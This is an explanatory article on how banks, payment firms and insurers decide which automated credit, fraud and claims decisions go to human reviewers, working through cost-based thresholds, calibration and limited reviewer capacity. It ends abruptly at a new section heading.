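# Human review of automated credit, fraud and claims decisions in financial services

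## How automated credit, fraud and claims decisions are made

Banks, payment firms and insurers receive far more loan applications, card payments and claims than their staff could read, so computer models make a large share of the decisions. An automated decision is an approval, refusal, block, hold or payment that a system makes without a person judging the case. Underwriters in lending, fraud analysts in payments and claims handlers in insurance decide the rest. Which cases reach them, and when, depends on a few numbers the firm sets in advance, how many staff it has and sometimes the law. The three fields use similar systems but work at very different speeds, which limits where a person can step in.

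### A loan, a payment and a claim

Suppose a woman in the UK applies on a lender's website to borrow £8,000 over four years. The lender takes her income and rent from the form and buys her file from a credit reference agency, a company that collects records of people's debts and missed payments. Before using any model, the lender applies fixed policy rules, such as rejecting anyone who is under 18 or whose identity it cannot confirm.

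If she passes, a model turns the data into a score, which in lending estimates how likely the applicant is to default. The lender automatically approves applications that score below one threshold, say 4%, and refuses those that score above another, say 12%. Hers scores 6%, so it goes to an underwriter, who may ask for payslips before deciding. An automatic decision can take minutes, while the underwriter's may take a few days. The lender then sends her a notice of the outcome. If it refuses, she can ask it to look again, complain formally, and take an unresolved complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

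Part of the underwriter's job is to use information that a model handles badly. The FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024), from the US agency that insures bank deposits, separates "hard" information, such as the figures in financial statements, from "soft" information, such as a loan officer's impression of a business plan. The boundary between the two is not fixed. An officer can turn that impression into hard information by giving the plan a numeric rating, while the figures in financial statements may mean little to someone who does not know the applicant's industry.

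That evening the same woman spends £90 at an online shop. Her card issuer, the bank that gave her the card, receives a request with the amount, the merchant, the country and often some details of her device. The issuer adds her spending history and applies fixed rules to check whether she has reported the card stolen and whether she has the money. A model then scores the chance of fraud. It has only milliseconds to do this because she is still at the checkout, and no analyst can read a case in that time.

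The issuer therefore handles doubtful payments differently from doubtful loans. It can ask the cardholder to confirm the payment in her banking app, or it can let the payment through and queue it for an analyst, who may freeze the card afterwards. (A bank transfer allows more time, because the bank can hold the money while someone phones the customer.) If the issuer blocks the payment, the cardholder may see only a checkout message telling her to try another card, and she must call the bank to begin a complaint.

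A week later she reverses into a bollard and claims on her motor policy. The insurer receives her account of the accident, photographs and a garage's estimate. It applies rules to check that the policy was in force that day, that it covers the driver and that the repair costs more than the excess, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. One model may estimate the repair cost from the photographs while another scores the chance that the claim is invalid. If the bill is small and the score is low, the insurer can pay almost at once. Otherwise a handler takes over and may send an engineer, and the claim takes days or weeks. The insurer writes to her with the result, which she can dispute by the same route as the loan decision.

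A high risk score is less decisive in claims than in credit or fraud. A lender owes an applicant no loan, so it can reject a high-scoring application outright. An insurer has already sold its customer cover and needs a ground in the policy, or evidence of fraud, to withhold payment. A high-scoring claim is therefore a natural candidate for referral to an investigator.

### The three-way split and where people enter

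Automated systems commonly approve a case, send it to a person, or refuse or block it, though payments and claims systems vary this pattern in the ways just described. The cases sent to a person are those with scores between two thresholds, a range called the review band. If a lender sets both thresholds at the same score, the model decides every application, and if it sets them far enough apart, underwriters see every application. The right thresholds depend on the costs of wrongly approving and wrongly refusing applications.

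Confidence-based escalation sends a case to a person when the model's confidence is too low for an automated decision. Firms also escalate cases for other reasons, such as a large sum or signs that a customer is in difficulty, which can appear whatever the customer's score. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, published examples of good practice in October 2026. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes one of these examples, a firm that keeps a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot uses to flag people who may need a human adviser.

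In pre-emptive review, an underwriter judges an application before the decision takes effect. If she departs from the model's recommendation, that is an override. Most people picture pre-emptive review when they think of human involvement, and it is the only kind that can prevent an error from reaching the customer in that case.

Review on request comes after the decision, when the customer asks a person to reconsider it. It costs the firm less because most customers never ask. It mainly uncovers errors that hurt customers, since people wrongly refused credit have a reason to complain and people paid on an invalid claim do not.

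Sample audits can catch errors that complaints miss. A reviewer draws a set of finished cases, including ones the system approved without human review, and judges them afresh. Firms appear to be weaker at this sort of follow-up than at checks before launch. In the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys of UK firms, respondents widely reported human approval and review before deployment, but significantly fewer reported ongoing monitoring or periodic review, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

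People also influence automated decisions when they set the thresholds, which is easy to overlook because no customer's file is open at the time. A risk committee that lowers the refusal threshold from 12% to 10% changes the treatment of every later applicant who scores between the two, whereas an underwriter's override changes only one outcome. The FCA's examples also emphasise this level of control, with senior managers personally accountable for the systems and triggers for escalation. The people who set the thresholds also need a way to stop a model that malfunctions. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, in which 42% of banks had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses preset limits.

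### False positives and false negatives

Two kinds of error occur in all three fields. Their names come from testing, where a "positive" is a case the test marks as bad. A false positive is a sound borrower, genuine payment or valid claim that the firm refuses, blocks or holds. A false negative is a loan that will default, a fraud or an invalid claim that the firm lets through.

| Field | False positive | Who bears it | False negative | Who bears it |
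|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid | The applicant, who goes without or pays more elsewhere; the lender forgoes the interest | The lender approves a loan that defaults | The lender, which loses money; the borrower, left with debt and a damaged credit file |
| Card payments | The issuer blocks a genuine payment | The cardholder, and the shop that loses a sale | A fraudulent payment goes through | The issuer, the shop or the cardholder, depending on the type of payment and the law |
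| Motor claims | The insurer refuses or holds a valid claim | The policyholder, who waits or pays for the repair | The insurer pays an invalid claim | The insurer, and other customers through their premiums |

A hold counts as a false positive even if the customer eventually gets the money. A firm that counts only final refusals will miss the harm to someone who goes three weeks without a car.

The firm also sees mistaken approvals much more easily than mistaken refusals. A default appears in the lender's accounts, but the lender can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because she never received the loan. The firm therefore learns the outcome only for some cases, and its own decisions determine which ones. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels.

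Customers seem to judge the fields differently. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* reports that 75% of 4,073 US adults surveyed in autumn 2025 were at least somewhat concerned that artificial intelligence (AI) in financial services could lead to bias or unfair treatment. Only a minority reported good experiences with it, except in fraud detection. People seem to value the protection more than they mind wrongly blocked payments, though a survey of the general public provides little information about the few whom a block leaves unable to pay.

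### What a score of 10% means

A calibrated score can be read as the probability that a case turns out bad. For example, if 1,000 borrowers score 3% and another 1,000 score 10%, about 30 in the first group and about 100 in the second will default.

Now suppose that 60 and 200 default instead. The model still ranks the groups correctly, which is enough for a lender that only wants to know which group is safer. But this lender's thresholds of 4% and 12% no longer work as intended. It automatically approves the lower-risk group, whose true risk of 6% belongs in the review band, and sends the higher-risk group to underwriters even though its true risk of 20% is far above the 12% at which the lender meant to refuse.

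Fraud models are especially prone to this because fraud is rare. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A model learns little from data in which nearly everything is genuine, so its builders may train it on a sample that is half fraud and half genuine. Within that sample, a score of 99% means 99 frauds for every genuine payment. Simple arithmetic corrects the score for live traffic, where there are 999 genuine payments for each fraud. The odds become 99 to 999, so the true chance of fraud is 99/(99 + 999), or about 9%. If nobody makes this correction, an analyst who takes the score at face value will be almost certain of fraud in cases where about ten out of eleven customers are honest.

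Calibration also worsens over time. A score that was right last year can be wrong after unemployment rises or fraudsters change their methods, and the lender can check it directly only on the loans it made. IT-Online reports that only 19% of the banks in the FT Longitude survey have real-time monitoring of model drift, the gradual slide of a model away from current conditions.

### Contestability and auditability

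Even a well-calibrated score is wrong about many individuals. If 10% of a group will default, a lender that refuses the whole group also refuses the 90% who would not. Contestability is the customer's practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, respond to them and get the decision changed. Auditability is the ability of an outsider, such as a regulator, to reconstruct how the firm made a decision and test whether it was sound.

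A firm can document its automated decisions well but serve the affected customers badly, or the reverse. An insurer might log every input and model version yet send its customers a form letter, while a call centre might readily reverse refusals without recording why the system issued them. Consumer Reports also separates these concerns in its criteria for judging financial AI. One heading covers how easily someone can understand and correct a system, and another covers how well the company puts things right for the people it harms.

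Buying a model from a supplier makes its decisions harder to understand and explain. In a 2026 UK survey reported by Lewis Silkin, 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, where an unexplained refusal is likely to matter most.

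### How much firms have automated

The survey that comes closest to a direct measure is already out of date. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) collected answers from 118 firms and found some automated decision-making in 55% of AI use cases. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone but left critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight, much like the review band. That is about 13% of all use cases, and only 2% were fully autonomous.

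In its successor, published on 26 October 2026, 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, up from 75%. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns, however, that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, and that most of the detail rests on 105 full responses. Much of the new interest is in AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. About 80% of the full respondents had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and execute, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin notes that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

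The 2024 figure of 2% is a share of use cases and this one is a share of firms, so the match between them doesn't show that nothing has changed. Agents also have little to do with the ordinary scoring model that refuses a loan at 12%, which needs no planning and can act alone without being called an agent.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts worldwide AI adoption at 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk and underwriting. Claims management is among the less common uses. These shares include pilots. Fraud detection has a relatively high rate of full deployment, while most of the credit work is still in pilot or development.

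The number is much higher in the FT Longitude survey, where 299 of 300 banks use AI in credit and risk decision-making and 76% expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. The question is broader, since any use counts, and the sample contains only banks. SAS and Microsoft also sell this software. The 299 is believable as a count of banks with a model somewhere in the process. The 76% is a forecast, and it is hard to reconcile with the UK firms' caution about letting agents approve anything.

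Few US banks had automated small-business lending by 2022, the year of the survey behind the FDIC's report. The survey's questionnaire, the Census Bureau's *Small Business Lending Survey 2022* (2022), defined automated underwriting as underwriting and decision-making without manual or human intervention. The FDIC reports that, excluding credit cards, one bank in ten had a scoring system that could automate at least part of the underwriting for some loans. Fewer than one in thirty approved any loans automatically, and fewer than one in a hundred would do so for a loan of $250,000. These are shares of banks, so the share of loans that no underwriter reads could be much higher if the few banks that approve automatically are large lenders.

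## How error costs decide which cases go to a person

The lender in the earlier example approved loans scoring below 4% and refused those scoring above 12%. A firm can calculate such thresholds if it can price each kind of error and a reviewer's time. The calculation is short, but the prices are harder to settle, partly because the firm's mistakes also cause losses for others.

### The threshold without a reviewer

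Suppose a customer asks her bank to send £500 to someone she has never paid before. Let p be the probability that the transfer is fraudulent, as given by a calibrated score. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative (letting a fraud through) and C_FP the cost of a false positive (refusing a genuine transfer). Correct decisions cost nothing. This bank repays fraud victims in full, so C_FN is £500. It estimates that it loses £50 of business for each genuine transfer it refuses, so C_FP is £50.

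Automatic approval then costs the bank p × C_FN on average, and automatic refusal costs it (1 − p) × C_FP. Refusal is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With these costs, the threshold is 50/550, or 9.1%. Ten out of eleven transfers at that score are genuine, but the bank would lose as much by allowing the one fraud as by refusing all ten honest customers. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both would not change it.

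*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out a general rule for estimating the probability of each outcome, calculating the expected cost of each action, and choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. A bank can therefore rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The paper's formula also covers correct decisions that have their own costs or benefits. In that case, the cost of an error is how much worse it is than the correct decision in the same case.

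Standard software doesn't base the threshold on error costs unless someone configures it to. Scikit-learn is a widely used Python library for building models. Its worked example *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* gives the default threshold as 50% and warns that this is most likely not the best one. A threshold of 50% is right only when the two errors cost the same. In the bank's case, it would let through a transfer with a 30% chance of fraud, at an expected cost of £150, compared with £35 for refusing it.

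The scikit-learn example uses a public set of German loan applications that includes a table of costs. Approving a borrower who defaults costs 5, refusing one who would have repaid costs 1, and correct decisions cost 0. Elkan calls this table incoherent because a bank's cash flow after a refusal is the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. He compares two banks with four customers each. The first has one customer of each kind, so it gains 1 on the repaid loan and loses 5 on the default, for a net loss of 4. The second has four repaid loans and gains 4. The banks' results differ by 8, but their total costs under the table are 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

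This mistake does not change the threshold, which is one in six whether the bank counts the forgone profit as a cost of refusing or as a gain from approving. This is because, for each kind of applicant, the gap between the right and wrong decision is the same under both methods. The mistake also does not affect comparisons between two models on the same applicants. But the totals are misleading when a bank compares groups with different shares of good borrowers, such as this year's applicants and last year's.

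### Adding a reviewer

Now let the bank hold the transfer while an analyst looks at it, at a cost c of £5. She will make some mistakes. Her sensitivity, s, is the share of bad cases that she refuses, and her specificity, t, is the share of sound cases that she approves. Sending a case to her costs, on average,

c + p × (1 − s) × C_FN + (1 − p) × (1 − t) × C_FP

The first term pays for her time, the second for the frauds she misses and the third for the genuine transfers she wrongly stops. Setting this below the cost of automatic approval gives the bottom of the review band:

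p > (c + (1 − t) × C_FP) / (s × C_FN + (1 − t) × C_FP)

Setting it below the cost of automatic refusal gives the top:

p < (t × C_FP − c) / (t × C_FP + (1 − s) × C_FN)

*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives a more general pair of formulas, which allow the cost of handing a case to a reviewer to differ between good and bad cases. Including the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes in those two costs produces the limits above.

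For a perfect analyst, s and t both equal 1, so the limits simplify to c/C_FN and 1 − c/C_FP, and the bank should send her every transfer with a fraud probability between 1% and 90%. If she instead catches 80% of frauds and passes 95% of genuine transfers, the range narrows to between 1.9% and 28.8%. These accuracy figures are invented for the example, and measured ones vary a good deal.

| Chance of fraud | Approve automatically | Refuse automatically | Perfect reviewer | Fallible reviewer |
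|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £5.00 | £49.50 | £5.00 | £8.48 |
| 5% | £25.00 | £47.50 | £5.00 | £12.38 |
| 20% | £100.00 | £40.00 | £5.00 | £27.00 |
| 50% | £250.00 | £25.00 | £5.00 | £56.25 |
| 95% | £475.00 | £2.50 | £5.00 | £100.13 |

The analyst's mistakes barely change the bottom of the band, but they lower the top from 90% to 28.8%. At a score of 50%, half the transfers are frauds. Automatic refusal would stop all of these frauds, but the analyst releases one in five. So a bank that has staff check the transfers it is about to block will lose money on many of them, at least by its own accounting.

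Even a band as wide as 1% to 90% may contain few cases, because scores tend to bunch at the extremes. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, report this pattern in their own record-matching system, where most pairs of records are either very likely or very unlikely to match. In fraud detection, where perhaps one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, most scores should lie well below 1%. It takes a separate calculation to find how many cases fall inside the band and whether the bank has enough analysts to review them.

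Review is worth most at the single threshold, where automatic approval and automatic refusal have the same expected cost. At that threshold, 9.1%, each costs £45.45, which is C_FN × C_FP / (C_FN + C_FP). A perfect analyst removes all of that expected loss, and a fallible one with sensitivity s and specificity t removes a fraction s + t − 1 of it. For the analyst in the example the fraction is 0.75, so the bank could pay up to £34.09 for her to look at that transfer. If a review cost more, it would not be worthwhile at any score. An analyst who approves everything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the fraction is zero and the £5 review removes none of the expected loss.

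If the customer sends £5 instead of £500 and the other prices stay the same, the single threshold rises to 50/55, or 90.9%. For a perfect analyst, the bottom of the review band is now 5/5, or 100%, and the top is still 90%, so there is no band. An automatic decision costs at most £4.55 on average, at the threshold, which is less than the £5 cost of a review. The bank should therefore approve every such transfer scoring below 90.9% and refuse the rest without review.

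Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, simulated referral on 15 public datasets to estimate how often reviewers can err before referral stops saving money. They set the cost of a missed bad case at 10 times that of a false alarm and assumed reviewers make both kinds of mistake at the same rate. Referral saved money while that rate stayed below about 18%. The formula above gives a similar result. If a review costs half as much as a false alarm, one of the costs they tested, even the case that benefits most from review stops being worth referring when reviewers err 22.5% of the time. A system that also refers cases that benefit less would break even at a lower error rate.

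### Why the least certain cases can be the wrong ones

Confidence-based escalation uses a simpler rule: a person reviews the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. The idea goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which studied pattern-recognition systems that can leave a case undecided. This literature calls that a "reject", so a rejected loan application is one that goes to an underwriter. Under Chow's rule, the system rejects a case when the probability of its best answer falls below a fixed threshold, which depends on the cost of a rejection relative to the cost of an error.

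Chow also showed that the error rate follows from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Suppose a bank lowers the threshold so that 1,000 more cases go to a perfect reviewer. If the model's best answer in each case has a 10% chance of being wrong, the bank prevents about 100 errors. If the model's scores are calibrated, the bank can calculate this from them before it knows the outcome of any case.

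Chow's rule is the special case of the review band in which both errors cost the same. If each error costs £50 and a perfect review costs £5, the band runs from 10% to 90%. Muric and Minton also centre reviews on 50%, for a firm that can review only a limited number of cases and wants as many correct decisions as possible, treating both kinds of error as equally bad. A perfect review of a case then raises the expected number of correct decisions by the smaller of p and 1 − p. This gain is greatest at 50%, so the firm should start there and work outwards. Muric and Minton mention that a firm could weight the errors by cost, but leave this outside their paper.

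With unequal costs, a perfect review is worth the smaller of p × C_FN and (1 − p) × C_FP, less its own price. For the £500 transfer, the fraud probability at which review is worth most falls from 50% to 9.1%. Suppose the bank refers every transfer on which its model's confidence is below 80%, which means scores between 20% and 80%. This confidence rule approves some transfers that should be reviewed and reviews others that should be refused. A transfer with a 10% chance of fraud goes straight through, because the model's confidence that it is genuine is 90%. The expected cost is £50, although the fallible analyst could have handled it for £17.25. A transfer with a 60% chance of fraud goes to the analyst at an expected cost of £66, when refusing it would have cost £20. Only transfers with scores between 20% and 28.8% are reviewed under both the confidence rule and the cost rule.

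Guan and Zhang (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, note that existing methods either ignore the difference in cost between the two errors or need cost figures that the firm may not have. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, add that referral based on the model's confidence ignores whether the person will do any better, and that the methods that do model the person have mostly treated the two errors as equally bad.

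Singh and colleagues compared a rule based on confidence alone with one that accounts for costs, and the cost-aware rule cost less, as expected from the algebra. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for the cost-aware rule's mean cost per case, 0.021 in a table and 0.313 in the text. On one of the datasets, which covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, they report that referral reduced expected default losses by 13.6% compared with a single cost-based threshold. Their basic cost formula assumes the reviewer makes no errors.

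Referring low-confidence cases makes more sense when confidence means how closely a case resembles past ones, rather than how far its score is from 50%. A lender might score two applicants at 5%, one of whom resembles thousands of past borrowers while the other resembles none. The cost formula treats them alike because it uses only the score. But the second score could easily be wrong, and an underwriter may learn a lot by asking questions. The method that Singh and colleagues tested refers cases that look unlike either class, as the second applicant might, as well as cases that could plausibly belong to both. A firm can use costs to set the band of scores it refers, and also refer unfamiliar cases outside that band.

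### Costs that vary with the amount

The £500 and £5 transfers show that one pair of thresholds cannot suit every payment. If the bank's loss from a fraud equals the amount sent, and everything else stays as before, the thresholds for the fallible analyst change as follows.

| Amount | Refuse above this score, without a reviewer | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| £5 | 90.9% | None |
| £50 | 50.0% | 17.6% to 73.9% |
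| £500 | 9.1% | 1.9% to 28.8% |
| £5,000 | 1.0% | 0.2% to 4.1% |

Review becomes worth its cost at about £7.70. At £5,000, the review band stops at a 4.1% chance of fraud, because a missed fraud is so expensive that the bank would rather refuse about 24 honest customers along with one fraudster than rely on the analyst to catch the fraud.

Elkan gives a version for card payments with more realistic entries. Approving a genuine payment of x dollars earns the bank 2% of x, and approving a fraud loses x. Refusing a genuine payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraud is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud and help to catch the criminal. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud exceeds 40%. The threshold falls to 15.5% at $100 and 3.8% at $1,000. It never drops below about 2%, however large the payment, because the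 bank's earnings from genuine payments also grow with the amount.

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) later built on this idea by deriving a separate threshold for each transaction from its own costs, then training models to minimise those costs directly. The simpler approach, an ordinary fraud score with a threshold that depends on the amount, is still competitive. *From Prediction to Decision* (2026), which trains a more elaborate model on synthetic card payments, treats the simpler approach as the strongest fair baseline.

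*FraudFox* (2026), which describes a fraud-detection system for online orders, calls it straightforward but wrong to refer the payments with the largest expected loss (the amount multiplied by the probability of fraud). In the bank example, a £500 transfer with a 5% chance of fraud and a £28 transfer with a 90% chance both carry an expected loss of about £25. The £500 transfer should go to the analyst, since refusing it would probably turn away an honest customer. The £28 transfer should be refused outright, at an expected cost of £5, because the customer is probably a thief.

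In lending, the amount at risk is what the borrower might not repay. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) sets the cost of a missed default in proportion to the customer's credit line. The cost of a wrong refusal is the profit the lender gives up, minus what it expects to earn by lending to someone else. An £8,000 loan and an £800 loan therefore need different thresholds even if the applicants have the same score. The difference between the thresholds may be smaller than in payments, because the forgone profit also rises with the size of the loan.

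A firm that tracks only the number of errors can misjudge what they cost. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated automatic approval on three public datasets and compared fraud's share of the number of approved payments with its share of their value. The share by value was 3.17 times the share by number in two days of European card payments, but 0.043 times in a set of cryptocurrency transactions. A firm relying on a limit such as "no more than 0.1% of approved payments may be fraudulent" would therefore underestimate its losses in the first dataset and overestimate them in the second.

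### When the score is wrong

A miscalibrated score puts cases on the wrong side of a threshold, as it did for the earlier lender. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a study of fraud detection in business software, makes good calibration a condition of setting thresholds by cost. The formulas give the cost of such mistakes if the true risk is again twice the score. The bank approves a £500 transfer scoring 1.5% at an average cost of £15, when sending it to the fallible analyst would have cost £10.43. It sends one scoring 20% to the analyst at an average cost of £46.50, when refusing it would have cost £30.

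Small errors in the model's estimate matter most at the bottom of the band. An estimate of 1% when the true probability of fraud is 2% puts the transfer on the wrong side of the band's lower limit, whereas the bank would refuse the transfer at either 50% or 51%. In fraud detection, far more cases lie near 1% than near 50%.

When the scores are well calibrated, the calculated threshold seems to be about right. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) tested this on computer security alerts, with a missed attack costing 10 times as much as a false alarm, the same ratio as in the bank example. After calibration, the total cost of errors was close to its lowest at the predicted threshold of 9.1% for both models tested.

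Poor calibration can also make reviewers look more valuable than they are. Singh and colleagues set the cost of a false alarm at 1 and calculated the highest price at which referral still saves money. That price rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a missed bad case rose from 5 to 50. With calibrated scores and a threshold set by cost, no review could be worth more than 1, because the system can always refuse the case and lose at most that amount. A break-even price above 4 therefore suggests that the automated decisions relied on bad probabilities. If so, correcting the scores could have produced some of the reviewers' apparent savings at almost no cost per case.

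Elkan recommends training the model on the data as they are, then applying the costs to its probability estimates. Some models rank cases well but give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. For those, he suggests finding the threshold by trial instead of calculating it. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, uses this method. It tries every score in a set of past cases as a threshold, adds up the errors at a cost of 50 for each missed fraud and 1 for each false alarm, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total. At that threshold, the system missed 13 frauds and raised 34 false alarms, for a total cost of 684.

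This avoids the need for calibrated scores, but selective labels limit what a lender can learn from it, because the lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approved. Defaults among those borrowers could show that it should refuse more people, but it would struggle to discover that it was already refusing too many.

### Whose losses count

The *SecureBank* paper describes its 50 to 1 ratio as an experimental assumption, not an estimate of banks' actual losses. Other work defines the costs more specifically, mostly from the firm's side. In *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015), a missed card fraud costs the amount of the payment, and a false alarm costs only the administrative work of investigating it. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes bank-level research that counts a false alarm as the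 cost of contacting the cardholder. Neither measure includes the harm to a cardholder whose payment is wrongly declined, for example at a petrol station.

Some authors also include a cost for inconveniencing genuine customers. Elkan assigns $20 to an annoyed customer. *FraudFox* has a term for "friction", which it measures as the fall in what a wrongly investigated customer will spend with the firm over her lifetime, or as the price of a coupon to placate her. Deng compares automation with reviewing everything. Automation saves review fees and blocks some frauds that a reviewer would have missed, but it approves others that she would have caught. Deng also adds a friction charge proportional to the value of the genuine payments blocked. He presents his break-even figures as a sensitivity test and warns against reading them as market prices.

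The usual defence, that lost business already reflects the customer's loss because people whom a bank treats badly will leave, is only partly true. It is weakest for those with the most to lose, such as someone with a thin credit file and no other lender. She cannot take her business elsewhere, so treating her badly costs the firm little. The credit matrix described above widens the gap, because the lender recovers part of its loss by lending to another applicant, while the woman it refused recovers nothing. The theory does not require firms to leave out the customer's own loss. Elkan says that costs need not be money, and gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples.

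Including the customer's losses raises the thresholds considerably. Assume that a wrongly refused £500 transfer costs the customer £150, perhaps because she loses a deposit on a flat. C_FP then rises from £50 to £200 while the other costs stay the same, and the single threshold rises from 9.1% to 28.6%. With the fallible analyst, the review band moves from 1.9%–28.8% to 3.7%–63.8%.

Counting the customer's loss has the largest effect on transfers with a high chance of fraud, where it sends more cases to review. If only the bank's costs count, refusing a transfer with a 40% chance of fraud costs £30 and reviewing it costs £46.50, so the system blocks it without review. With the customer's loss included, refusal costs £120 and review £51, so the case should go to a person. Review decreases among transfers with a low chance of fraud. Those between 1.9% and 3.7% no longer go to the analyst, because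 she sometimes stops genuine transfers and that mistake now costs more.

Waiting for a reviewer can also hurt the customer. If holding a genuine transfer costs the customer another £10, the band narrows to between 6.0% and 62.5%. About two-thirds of the narrowing is at the low end, where nearly all held transfers are genuine.

A bank that counts only its own costs can also be too lenient. The example so far has assumed that the bank repays every victim. Suppose instead that victims bear the £500 loss themselves, and each fraud costs the bank only £50 in staff time and complaints. On its own costs alone, the bank should now let through any transfer with less than a 50% chance of fraud. Including the victim's £500 and the £150 that a wrongly refused customer loses lowers the threshold to 26.7%, close to the 28.6% that the same calculation gives when the bank reimburses victims. Liability rules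 can move a bank's preferred threshold from 9.1% to 50% while the best threshold for everyone together hardly changes.

In practice, a firm cannot see how much a refusal harms each customer. A blocked transfer can delay a birthday present or lose someone a home. An average hides this difference, and the firm cannot rely on asking customers how much a delay would harm them, because some of the people it asks would be fraudsters. When error costs are unknown, Guan and Zhang instead limit the share of good cases and the share of bad cases that the system may refer. This makes the problem easier to compute, but someone still has to choose the limits, and any choice implies a view about how much each error matters.

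Running the formulas backwards, from thresholds to costs, recovers that view. The 2013 paper on cost-free learning defines "equivalent" costs in this way. Take the lender with thresholds of 4% and 12%. If its underwriters were perfect, those thresholds would mean that a default costs it 22 times as much as a wrong refusal, and that a review costs 88% as much as a wrong refusal. On an £8,000 loan, even if a default lost the lender the whole amount, a wrong refusal would cost about £364 and a review £320, which is a lot for reading a few payslips. Either the lender expects its underwriters to make many mistakes, which would narrow the band, or it chose its thresholds without doing this calculation.

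## Sending cases to a limited number of reviewers

The costs of errors and reviews determine where the review band begins and ends, but they don't limit how many cases fall inside it. On a busy day, the bank in the earlier example might find 400 transfers in the band and have enough analysts to read 250. It must then choose which 250 the analysts read and decide the rest automatically.

### Ranking by the loss a review avoids

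Suppose five transfers arrive together and the analysts have time to review only two. As before, a wrong refusal costs £50, a missed fraud costs the amount sent, a review costs £5, and the analysts catch 80% of frauds and pass 95% of genuine transfers. The saving from a review is the expected cost of the cheaper automatic decision minus the expected cost of sending the case to an analyst.

| Amount | Chance of fraud | Amount × chance | Cheaper automatic decision | Saving from review |
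|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 30% | £30 | Approve, at £30.00 | £17.25 |
| £500 | 5% | £25 | Approve, at £25.00 | £12.63 |
| £2,000 | 1% | £20 | Approve, at £20.00 | £8.53 |
| £500 | 25% | £125 | Refuse, at £37.50 | £5.63 |
| £5,000 | 10% | £500 | Refuse, at £45.00 | −£62.25 |

Reviewing the top two saves £29.88. Reviewing the two cases with the highest scores instead would save £22.88. Reviewing the two with the largest expected fraud losses, which *FraudFox* warns against, would leave the bank £56.63 worse off than with no review.

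A third review would save another £8.53. Economists call this value of one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price. The bank can use this idea to select the same two cases without ranking them. It adds a surcharge of, say, £10 to the £5 price of every review and sends an analyst only the cases that are still worth reviewing. For £500 transfers, the surcharge narrows the review band from 1.9%–28.8% to 4.3%–22.0%. Transfers that drop out at the bottom go through and those at the top are refused, so when staff are short, the bank also refuses more honest customers without a review. The £5 already covers the analyst's time, so a shadow price that stays well above zero is a reason to hire.

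Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove a general rule for a given model and a cap on the share of cases that people may judge. The best policy sends a case to a person when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a fixed amount, called the shadow price. This amount is just high enough to keep reviews within the cap, and it is zero if there are enough reviewers for every case they would improve. The experiments cover content moderation and scientific discovery, so they provide no figures for finance.

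Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) prove in *A new perspective on classification* that a firm should put its most valuable cases first even if it doesn't know how many its staff will get through. Suppose the analysts will certainly read one transfer and have a 50% chance of reaching a second. Putting the £17.25 case before the £12.63 case saves £23.56 on average, while the reverse order saves £21.25. Whenever a list puts a less valuable case ahead of a more valuable one, the firm could save more on average by swapping a pair of cases.

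Vanderschueren and colleagues also object to how firms train the underlying models. Ordinary training gives accurate probabilities the same weight for payments that no analyst will read as for those near the top of the list. They instead trained models to rank the cases directly, weighting each position by the chance that staff would reach it. These models produced higher expected profit than ordinary classifiers in several fields. However, a bank still has to decide the unread cases, and for that it needs a probability as well as a rank.

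### Cases that arrive one at a time

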